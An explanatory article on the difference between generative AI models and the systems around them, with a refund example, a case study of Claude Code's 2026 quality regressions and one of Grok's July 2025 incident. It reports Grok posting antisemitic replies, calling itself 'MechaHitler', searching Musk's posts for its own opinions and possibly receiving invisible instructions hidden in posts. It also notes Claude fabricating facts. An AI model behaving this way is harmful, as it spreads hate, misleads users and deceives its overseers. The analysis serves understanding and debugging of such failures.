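# Generative AI Models and Generative AI Systems: Why the Behaviour of the Whole Is Hard to Inspect

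## What a generative model is, and what a system adds to it

A generative model is a neural network trained on a very large number of examples to produce text, images, computer code or other content. ChatGPT, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and the chat windows on many shops' websites each contain at least one such model. They also contain instructions that the user never sees, a search function, stored notes about earlier conversations, connections to other software, and sometimes people who step in. The model and these other parts together make up a generative system.

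People tend not to distinguish the model from the system in ordinary speech, partly because companies sell both under one name. The distinction matters when something goes wrong. A person who asks why "the AI" gave a certain answer is asking about the system, and the cause may be in a part separate from the neural network.

### The model

Mathematically, a generative model is a conditional probability distribution. Write $c$ for the context, meaning everything the model receives in one call, and $y$ for the output. The model is then

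$$p_\theta(y \mid c)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted. A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on the context and on the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Feuerriegel, Hartmann and colleagues contrast generative modelling with discriminative modelling, which learns a boundary between classes, in *Generative AI* (2023). A discriminative model could sort a shop's mail into refund requests and everything else. A generative model learns a distribution over possible texts, so it can write replies to that mail.

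Once training ends, $\theta$ stays fixed (each new version a company releases is a different model), so the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. If an assistant "remembers" a customer, other software stored a note and put it back into the context. The output is also a random draw, so the same context can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most probable tokens.

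*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) starts from the premise that everything a language model does depends on its context window, the text it can take in at once. This is slightly overstated, since the model's weights matter too. But with the weights fixed, only the context and the random sampling can differ between calls.

### The loop around the model

A separate program, called the harness, assembles the model's input (the context), runs the model's tool calls and decides when to call the model again. A tool call is a model output that the harness carries out as an action, such as a search, a file edit or a payment. The context may include the system prompt (standing instructions that the system's builder places before the user's message), the user's message and the conversation so far. It may also include text from retrieval, which is a search of documents or the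 web, and from memory, which is information that the system stored about earlier use.

Let $s_t$ be the state of the system at step $t$: the system prompt, the user's message, the documents available for search, the memory and the history. One turn of the loop then looks like this:

- $c_t = B(s_t)$. The harness builds a context from the current state.
- $y_t \sim p_\theta(y \mid c_t)$. The model samples an output.
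- $r_t = E(y_t)$. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it and collects the result.
- $s_{t+1} = U(s_t, y_t, r_t, h_t)$. The output, the result and anything a human did at this step, $h_t$, change the state for the next call.

The weights appear in only one of the four lines. If the loop runs once without a tool call, the result is a plain question and answer, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats as the degenerate case of an agent.

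The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) follows this pattern closely. It sets up the system prompt and the tools, builds the context, calls the model, and checks whether the output is a final answer or a tool call. After a tool call, it collects the result and measures the length of the accumulated context. If the context exceeds a threshold, the harness compacts it before repeating the loop, so the model then works from a shortened version of its history. The harness composes the system prompt from modules, one of which is memory from earlier sessions, so two users of the same product can start from different standing instructions.

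"Harness" has no settled definition. The strictest, in *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), requires a loop, tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a spending limit. By that test, a chatbot that answers once and stops has no harness, although some program still assembles its input. Other writers reserve the word "scaffold" for whatever a builder prepares before the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction because harnesses keep rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts a broader definition, "Agent = Model + Harness", and counts even the temperature and the choice of which model to call as parts of the harness.

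### A refund that should not have happened

An imaginary shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes to the shop's assistant that their headphones hurt and asks to return them. The headphones cost £120 and arrived 45 days ago, but the assistant grants the refund.

At the first step the harness collects the system prompt, the customer's message and a stored note about this customer. It also searches the shop's policy documents and adds the passage on returns. The model then outputs a tool call, which is a line of text that names a tool and an order number. The harness, not the model, uses this to retrieve the order record from the database. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) describes the same division of labour for web search in ChatGPT, where an orchestration program performs the search and then rewrites the prompt to include the results.

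At the second step the context also contains the order record. The model produces another tool call, this time for a refund of £120. The harness checks that the amount is below the shop's limit for automatic refunds and sends the request to the payment system, which accepts it. At the third step the model writes a friendly message to the customer. The message contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

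The error could have come in at any of these places:

| Where | What went wrong | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The search returned last year's page, which allowed 60 days | The passage that the search returned, with its date |
| Stored note | Memory held the line "customer has extended returns", true only of an earlier order | The note and the conversation it came from |
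| System prompt | The shop had added "when in doubt, keep the customer happy" | The wording in force that day |
| Tool result | The database gave the delivery date of a replacement cable, 12 days ago | The raw reply from the database |
| Staff edit | An employee had marked the account as an exception while dealing with another complaint | A log of edits with names and times |
| The model | The context held the right date and the right rule, and the model requested the refund anyway | The complete context, and repeated runs on it |

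All six rows end in the same friendly message. In the first five, the model may have responded reasonably to what it received. The rows also overlap. A better model might have noticed that the policy page carried last year's date, in which case both the page and the model are partly at fault.

### Why testing the parts singly is not enough

The shop's engineers might try to prevent such errors by testing each part. Suppose the assistant has ten on/off settings, such as memory, retrieval, the "keep the customer happy" line, and access to the order database. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ configurations. Testing the basic version and each single change covers 11 of them, about 1 percent. Adding every pair of changes brings the total to 56. Because the model's output is random, one run per configuration proves little, and running all 1,024 configurations twenty times each would take 20,480 runs.

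This matters because settings can interact, so engineers can't always predict their combined effect by adding up the effect of each. Suppose a system includes the note "customer has extended returns" and an instruction to honour any commitment in the customer's notes. The assistant treats the note as background unless the instruction is also present, and the instruction has nothing to act on without the note. An engineer who starts from the basic version and switches on only one of them at a time therefore finds no fault.

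Working backwards from the failure doesn't give a clearer answer. The usual technique is ablation, which means removing one element at a time and measuring what changes. If the wrong refund disappears when either the note or the instruction is removed, each appears to account for 100 percent of the error, and the shares sum to 200 percent. If instead the outdated policy page and the staff edit were each enough to cause the refund, removing either one changes nothing, so ablation identifies neither as a cause.

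Statisticians can divide credit in such cases using the Shapley value, which averages an element's contribution over all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ elements. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method is poorly suited to these systems because most of the subsets are undefined or fail trivially. For example, an assistant that cannot reach the payment system grants no refunds, right or wrong, so its score without access doesn't measure how much payment access contributes to the error.

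Engineers can find some faults without testing every configuration. For ten on/off settings, six well-chosen configurations cover all four combinations of every pair. If one of those combinations reliably causes wrong refunds, at least one of the six tests will expose the problem, though it won't immediately identify the pair responsible. Tomczak (2024) is more optimistic, and argues in *Generative AI Systems* that one can check properties of a whole system by verifying its subsystems, provided they are compatible. Each subsystem's output must be a valid input for the next, in both form and meaning. The replacement cable example shows how demanding the requirement on meaning is, since the database returned a valid date in the right format, but for the wrong parcel.

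### Three ways of drawing the line

Where the model stops and the system starts depends a good deal on who is defining them. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) wrote *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an article on Berkeley's AI research blog, for developers. They call a system "compound" when several parts work together on a task, such as repeated model calls, a search component or outside software. By "model" they mean just a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next token. They wanted to persuade developers that engineering around a model often improves results more than further training does. Many developers were already doing this, and colleagues at the software company Databricks had found retrieval in 60 percent of applications that use language models. They also argue that compound systems give builders more control, since a builder can filter a model's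 outputs or attach citations that a reader can check. The refund assistant easily fits their definition of a compound system, but a bare web page that passes each message to one model hardly does, because it has so few interacting parts.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain with eight stages, because copyright lawyers need to know who made which choice. People create works, someone converts them into data, and someone compiles the data into training sets. A developer trains a base model, and the same developer or another one may fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. A company then releases the model or deploys it inside a service, users generate outputs, and developers use ratings of those outputs to adjust both the model and the system around it. In this account, a model by itself is "an inert artifact",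 and most users encounter it only as one component of a system. Retrieval and plug-ins are added at the generation stage, and each plug-in may have its own supply chain involving other companies. The shop's outdated policy page would enter at this stage, long after the developer had finished training the model.

Feuerriegel and colleagues, who write for researchers in business computing, distinguish three levels. GPT-4 is a model, ChatGPT is a system, and customer service is an application. A user interface and some data processing are enough to make a system, so the bare web page counts as one. The third level is useful in the refund case because the same system is fairly harmless when it drafts advertisements but expensive when it can send money.

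For someone tracing an error, the Berkeley definition is most useful for deciding what to test, and the supply chain for deciding whom to ask. Neither settles whether a given element belongs to the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define the model as the trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. The system adds an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. System prompts, document stores and temperature are therefore outside the model, while a small trained add-on that adjusts the weights is part of it. They devised the test for legal reasons, since the EU's AI Act, for example, gives separate duties to suppliers of models and suppliers of systems, but it works just as well for engineers.

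They also describe a criminal case that depended on the distinction between model and system. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers had argued that producing explicit text was an inherent ability of another company's language model, which they had plugged in. The court looked at the developers' own work around the model: the modified system prompts, the safety settings and the design of the conversations.

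### Where the line blurs

Some models learn during training to call particular tools. Zaharia and colleagues give Toolformer and Google's LaMDA as examples. Training then fits the model's weights to a specific search engine or calculator, so a builder who swaps the tool may get worse results even though every part works as specified.

Other products contain several models and a router that sends each request to one of them, often to save money. In the notation above, $\theta$ becomes $\theta_k$, and something outside the model picks $k$. Lee and colleagues repeat a rumour from 2023 that as many as sixteen GPT-4 models stood behind OpenAI's interfaces. A customer who got a sensible answer on Monday and a foolish one on Tuesday may have met two different models under one name. (A "mixture of experts", a single network in which only some sections work on each token, is a different matter. Sun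 and colleagues count it as one model, because its parts are of no use separately.)

Lee and colleagues describe both web applications and application programming interfaces (APIs) that add instructions to the user's prompt before it reaches the model. Developers and researchers usually reach a commercial model through an API and think of this as access to the model itself, so they may believe they are sampling from $p_\theta(y \mid c)$ when they are sampling from $p_\theta(y \mid a, c)$, where $a$ is a text they have never seen. A fair amount of research "on models" is therefore research on small systems. The companies' own labels do little to distinguish the two. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI moved from "model card" to "system card" for its documentation with GPT-4, whereas Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filters.

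### Opaque to whom?

Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) is the usual starting point on opacity in machine learning. Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result. Companies and states keep the workings secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning at scale does not match human ways of reasoning, so even an expert with full access may not understand how the algorithm reached its result. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes up a point of Burrell's that it considers underrated, that opacity depends on the observer as well as the system. A system that is understandable in principle can still be opaque in practice to a particular observer.

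The refund case has at least four observers. The customer sees a message and a payment. The shop is the deployer, the party that puts the system to use, and it can look up its system prompt, policy pages and staff's edits. The provider, which developed and supplies the model, holds the weights and knows any instructions its interface adds. It may also keep the contexts that pass through, but it cannot look into the order database or ask the employee. An auditor sees only what the others hand over. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes this as the normal condition of AI supply chains, in which each party has a limited view of the components. The shop and the provider could each hold part of the explanation.

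Burrell's worked examples were a handwriting recogniser and a spam filter, single models with a clear input and output. A generative system can be opaque in two separate ways. The network is opaque because nobody can read the reasons for an output off the weights. A researcher can repeat every multiplication and still have no reason that a customer would recognise as one. Work on interpretability, which tries to identify what the parts of a network compute, may reduce this. System-level opacity means that an observer cannot tell, from what they can see, which parts and interactions produced a behaviour. Perfect insight into the weights would show that the model had relied on the note about extended returns, but not that the note was wrong or who put it there.

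System-level opacity has three sources, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes people withhold information they have, such as the shop's system prompt or the provider's added instructions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this proprietary opacity and describes it as the simplest form, because a rule on disclosure or audit access can remove it. There can still be good reasons for secrecy. Schneider mentions that explanations can help attackers, and a customer who knew the exact limit for automatic refunds could exploit it.

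Disclosure rules cannot recover information that was never recorded. If the harness saved the conversation but not the passage that the search returned, and the shop has since replaced the page, nobody can check the first row of the table. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states, and that interpretability tools do not show which memories a system wrote, retrieved or ignored. Missing records are more a result of how systems are designed than of anything inherent in them, though. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that digital agents can preserve their tool calls, memory updates, policy checks and messages in detail. A shop that logs all of this knows far more about the refund than it would if a clerk had granted it in person.

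Some information is recorded but too entangled to interpret. Suppose the assistant read the old policy page in March and stored a note that this customer had 60 days for returns. The shop corrected the page in April, but the assistant relied on the note in May. Every step is in the logs, but the cause is two months back, in a different conversation, and the old version of the page no longer exists. Zhu and colleagues describe the same pattern within one run, where a mistake at step $t$ narrows the reasoning at $t+2$, affects the choice of tool at $t+4$ and appears as a failure at $t+7$. They add that the available explanations come in forms that do not combine. A map of the words that most influenced one output and a list of executed actions have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

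Good records do allow an experiment that is rarely possible with human decisions. If the shop kept the exact context from the second step, it can run the model on that context a hundred more times. Refunds in 97 runs would mean that the context made a refund very likely, and the engineers could then replace the policy passage or the note to see how the number changes. Refunds in only 3 runs would point to an unlucky draw. The experiment needs the same model version and settings, so if the provider has replaced the model since May, a replay in June tests the wrong one. Meeting this requirement is hard because systems change after release. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even an agent that has passed an audit may later behave differently because of updates, new tool connections or developers' modifications.

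## Claude Code in spring 2026: worse results from an unchanged model

In March and April 2026 many programmers complained that Claude had become worse at writing code. They were using Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic in which a Claude model reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, whereas a popular theory had been that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model to save computing power. None of the changes affected the API, which other developers use to access the same models.

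| Change | In force (2026) | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code "felt less intelligent" |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

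### Less effort by default

These models write out reasoning before they answer, and a setting called effort controls how much. The harness sends this setting with each request. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that effort also affects how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Changing the setting can therefore make the agent more careful or hastier, even though the model's weights stay the same.

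Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog in the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. The company later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

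### The caching bug

The harness resends the whole conversation on every call, including the model's earlier reasoning. To make this cheaper, Anthropic caches the processed input and reuses it if the next request begins with the same text. Cache entries expire when a session sits idle, and the next request's entire input must then be processed again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme case of a user who returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens. That one message could use up a noticeable share of the user's allowance.

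The engineers' fix was sensible. The first request after a long break would miss the cache anyway, so the harness could leave old reasoning out of that request to reduce the number of tokens processed. It would then go back to sending the full history.

Write $z_i$ for the reasoning at step $i$, $a_i$ for the action that followed and $r_i$ for its result. A normal context at step $t$ contains

$$(z_1, a_1, r_1), \ldots, (z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

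Because of the bug, the instruction to clear old reasoning stayed on for the rest of the session. Every later request kept only the latest block:

$$(a_1, r_1), \ldots, (a_{t-2}, r_{t-2}), (z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

The agent carried on working because its actions and their results were still in the context. The context showed, for example, that it had edited a file and that a test had then passed, but no longer showed why it had made the edit. Suppose that at step 3 the model had worked out that a function must keep a strange-looking argument because another program depends on it. By step 10 the context shows the edit without the reason, so the model may remove the argument as untidy or investigate the question again. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the harness treated the message as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current piece of work disappeared.

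Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users' allowances ran out early. Deleting a block of reasoning changes the text of the conversation, so it no longer matches the cached copy. According to Anthropic's documentation, a cache miss normally makes one turn slower and more expensive, after which the new text is in the cache. Here the text kept changing, which caused repeated misses. One heavy user's cost estimates assumed $1.50 per million tokens read from the cache and $15 per million without it. At those prices, processing 900,000 tokens costs $1.35 if all of them are read from the cache and $13.50 if none are.

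Anthropic called stale sessions a corner case, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison normally worked in them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Willison reported having 11 open and estimated spending more time in them than in fresh sessions.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with this line for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the company removed it.

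Limiting what the model writes between tool calls can harm its code, because that text stays in its context, where it can serve as working notes. Anthropic says that the wordiness of Opus 4.7 makes it smarter on hard problems.

A drop of 3 percentage points is easy to miss. If an agent solves about half of its tasks, the difference between two runs of $n$ separate tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$, which is 10 percentage points for 50 tasks. For a 3-point drop to equal two standard errors, each version has to run about 2,200 tasks, or fewer if both versions run the same tasks. The drop was even harder to identify for users who switched to Opus 4.7 on 16 April, because they received a new model and a new instruction on the same day.

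### Why Anthropic struggled to find the cause

Anthropic owned the model, the API and the harness, and could read all the code. It began investigating complaints in early March, but the changes overlapped and affected different users. A user who had manually set effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Another could have experienced both low effort and disappearing reasoning in the last days of March. Together, the complaints looked like a general decline with no single starting date.

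The complaints also resembled those that any AI product attracts. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned the theory that users had got used to something that once felt magical and were noticing more flaws. This was a reasonable suspicion, as Willison (2025) had remarked that such complaints often prove unfounded. Willison also reported an exception from August 2025, when a faulty upgrade of the software that runs the models degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

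At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of how the servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested a public build.

The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and trial use by staff. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The code involved Claude Code's handling of context, the API and the model's extended reasoning, so a reviewer who saw only one of these could easily approve it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) had announced an automated reviewer on 9 March, when the company was already using it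 on nearly every proposed change. Engineers later reran the reviewer on the faulty change, with all the relevant code repositories included to provide the necessary context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic's experience was not unusual. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of another coding harness, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks with the model held fixed. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks but used nearly twice as many tokens. The project's automated checks missed every drop in quality that the researchers documented, and changes to context management were among the riskiest. They note that users generally blame the model for such drops. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a 3-point fall between two neighbouring releases, so the finding on token use is firmer than the finding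 on quality.

By contrast, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that, on 45 hard tasks, a year of work on the harness changed little except the cost. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of them in a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in a current release. This kind of test would probably miss the caching bug, though, because benchmark runs don't usually sit idle for an hour.

### What users' own logs could show

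Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, posted the best-known outside audit on GitHub in early April. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. According to Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), Claude produced the text from Vanik's logs. The data covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, from 30 January to 1 April.

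According to the logs, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. User interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls, and later to 11.4.

Anthropic's report supports part of this. Lower effort from 4 March should mean less reasoning and fewer files read, and the audit found both in March. But the audit's data end on 1 April, so they include only the first week of the caching bug and end before the length limit was introduced. InfoQ's claim that the symptoms closely match all three causes therefore can't be right.

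The report also does not explain the earlier part of the decline. Reads per edit had fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. In a reply to the audit, Cherny pointed to the launch of Opus 4.6, which from 9 February set the length of its own reasoning. If that is the explanation, some of what users noticed did come from a new model.

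The size of the effect is uncertain too. The percentages imply fewer than 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one. Meanwhile, Vanik had gone from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across more projects. The audit also reports that a script looking for phrases such as "should I continue?" made 173 catches, all since 8 March. But Vanik added each phrase to the script after an incident, so the zero for earlier months is weak evidence that the behaviour was new.

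The audit's main claim was that quality fell as Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from users, a change that reached all of Vanik's sessions between 5 and 12 March. Cherny answered that the change affected only the display, and that the model still reasoned but its reasoning no longer appeared in local files. Vanik had already estimated the length of the reasoning from the signature attached to each block. In 7,146 cases where both were visible, the length of the signature correlated at 0.971 with the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before the hiding began. The estimate for March assumes that the correlation still held once the text was hidden.

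Local logs can therefore show an outsider what the agent did, in what order, and roughly how much it reasoned, but not the reasoning itself. Patrick McCanna warns anyone who has promised an audit trail that even the reasoning Claude Code displays on request is a summary. Ordinary session files also don't reveal why behaviour changed. A user who knew what to look for might have learned more by intercepting the requests leaving their own computer, which contained both the instruction to clear old reasoning and the length limit.

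Anthropic could see more. After users sent in the identifiers of five sessions, Cherny checked the company's records and found that every request was set to high effort. Yet on the turns where the model had made up facts, such as a version number, it had produced no reasoning. Cherny suspected that the model was allocating too little reasoning to some turns. The April report does not list this as a cause.

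### Product changes without notice

Anthropic had announced the effort change in a dialog and in its changelog, but *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users still felt the company had not drawn attention to it. One programmer who replied to Cherny had noticed only when the output got worse, and lost perhaps a day's work. When Axios asked about the complaints in mid-April, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post about the effort setting, although it had fixed the caching bug six days before the Axios article appeared. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the time of the full report, some users said they felt "gaslit". Many still suspected a shortage of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that its infrastructure was stretched but denied ever degrading its models intentionally.

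System prompt changes are harder to notice, because Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompts. InfoQ quotes a commenter who objected to the company changing the prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. It also relays a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained after the announced removal. The wording that this user quotes, "short and concise", differs from the 25-word limit, so it doesn't show that Anthropic failed to remove the line. Without a published prompt, though, most readers could not check. (The next case, Grok in July 2025, shows how much a few lines of system prompt can do.)

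### Ablation, and what Anthropic changed

Ablation did find the effect of the length limit, so at least this part of the system's opacity was reducible. The method suits system prompts well because the prompt's owner can see every line and delete each one in turn, running one more round of tests each time. But Anthropic says the line worsened results in combination with other prompt changes, so the measured 3% effect might be different in another prompt.

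Ablation would have been less useful for the caching bug. The fault arose after a session had been idle for an hour, a condition nobody had listed as something to remove, and a test that starts a fresh session never reaches the faulty state. Anthropic says users made the diagnosis possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

The company promised several changes:

- More employees will use the exact public build of Claude Code.
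- The automated reviewer will be able to read additional code repositories.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with continued ablation of individual lines and better tools for auditing changes.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might make the product less capable will get longer trial periods, more evaluations and a gradual release.
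- The company will explain product decisions in more depth on X and GitHub.

By July it had carried out some of this. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), two team members said that different models now have different system prompts and that a designated owner must approve every change to them. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the automated reviewer's tests. They were also building tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. For the newest models they had cut the prompt by 80%, which leaves fewer lines to interact. When asked whether they could be sure that a prompt change improved the product, Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence". Willison complained that the prompts were still unpublished, and Wu noted this as a feature request.

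The interview gives no figures on whether quality drops have become rarer. The code has also become harder for any one person to follow. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

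## Grok in July 2025: instructions, retrieved posts and public prompts

Grok is the name of both a family of language models from Elon Musk's company xAI and the products that use them. These products include a private chat assistant and a bot that replies publicly on the social network X when a user writes "@grok" in a post. The bot's context routinely contains text by strangers, including the post, the thread above it and any search results.

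On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". On 8 July the bot was praising Adolf Hitler. Maginative (2025) describes how, when a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, it named a "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time". When asked which historical figure would best deal with "anti-white hate", it chose Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. Turkey blocked some of its content for insulting President Erdoğan, and Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI disabled the bot that afternoon.

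### Eleven old instructions

xAI explained the episode on 12 July in a statement that the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update had changed code upstream of the bot. By mistake, the new code appended a set of outdated instructions to the bot's input. It stayed active for 16 hours. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and reported no effect on other services that use Grok models.

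There were eleven instructions, and most look harmless. Two of them asked Grok to reply in the language of the post and to make clear when it was guessing. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, xAI's engineers used ablation to pick out three lines as the culprits:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
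- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating information from the post.

None of the appended lines mentions Jews or Hitler. In an ordinary thread, such as one about gardening, they make Grok chattier and blunter, and a hateful reply remains unlikely. A hateful reply should also be unlikely in a hostile thread without these lines, since X had plenty of hostile threads before 7 July. But when the lines are present and the thread is hostile, reflecting the tone means reflecting an antisemite's tone, and the instruction to keep the reply engaging discourages a refusal. xAI also said that the lines reinforced any hate speech already in the same thread, so one hateful reply could make the next more likely.

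Developers usually train models to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message, and to give text from tools the least. *Who Controls the Conversation* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes this ranking, which should stop a stranger's post from taking over a model. It offered little protection here, because an instruction in the system prompt let lower-ranked text control Grok's reply.

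### How well the explanation fits

After deleting the instructions, xAI reran the posts and threads that had triggered the replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. This was the right experiment, but the company published no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three lines explain nearly all of the bad replies or only most of them.

The public evidence partly supports the explanation. In *No, Grok, No*, a collection of the replies written just before the launch of the next model, the blogger thezvi noted that by all reports the private assistant had behaved normally. This suggests that the configuration mattered, but it doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the posts, because the private assistant had neither. Some replies also had hidden causes. Users can put invisible instructions in a post, so a screenshot may not show everything Grok received.

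In thezvi's account, Grok was already telling users that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood before it posted about Hitler. The upstream change can explain the Hollywood replies only if they came after 11 pm on 7 July. xAI had also edited the bot's public system prompt over the holiday weekend. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new text included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A user quoted by thezvi noticed that xAI had also removed lines about being cautious with X posts and search results. Neumann and colleagues show from the edit history that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July. xAI's explanation covers the appended instructions but not what these edits contributed.

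### A surname from the web and opinions from Musk

xAI released Grok 4 within days of the incident. On 15 July it reported two more faults, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes.

The first concerned the question "What is your surname?" Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web. There it found the viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler, and it gave that as its answer. The loop ran as follows:

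1. The bot on X produced the name on 8 July.
2. Users and news outlets repeated it.
3. Grok 4 received a question about its name and requested a search.
4. The harness put the results into the context.
5. Grok 4 repeated the name, which gave people a new screenshot to post.

Grok 4 was a different model from the one behind the July posts, and it picked up its predecessor's answer from the web. Deleting the eleven instructions could not have prevented this, because the text was already on other people's web pages. xAI instead changed Grok 4's system prompt, telling the model to distrust third-party sources and avoid searching on questions about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked". The change covers only questions about identity, so Grok's public posts on other subjects can still come back to it as search results.

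The second fault appeared when users asked for Grok 4's opinion. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test that several people, including Willison, repeated. They asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for posts "from:elonmusk" on the subject and cited Musk's stance in its reasoning. It did the same when asked about abortion and US immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. If the question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", the answer was longer and drew on a range of sources.

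Grok's system prompt asked for sources representing all sides of contentious topics and contained no instruction to consult Musk. According to xAI, the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The harness supplied the search tool, but this use of it originated in the model. xAI added a line to the prompt asking for independent analysis and also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so the company itself attributed part of the fault to the weights.

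### Was the model at fault on 8 July?

xAI was probably right that the weights did not change overnight on 7 July. It does not follow that the model contributed nothing. With $a$ for the usual system prompt, the bot was sampling from

$$p_\theta(y \mid a, d, x)$$

and xAI's ablation compared this with $p_\theta(y \mid a, x)$. The difference measures what the instructions did to this particular model. To find out what the model contributed, an engineer would keep $a$, $d$ and $x$ and swap in another model's weights, $\theta'$. If the other model stayed polite, the instructions and Grok's weights would be jointly responsible, like the note and the instruction in the refund example.

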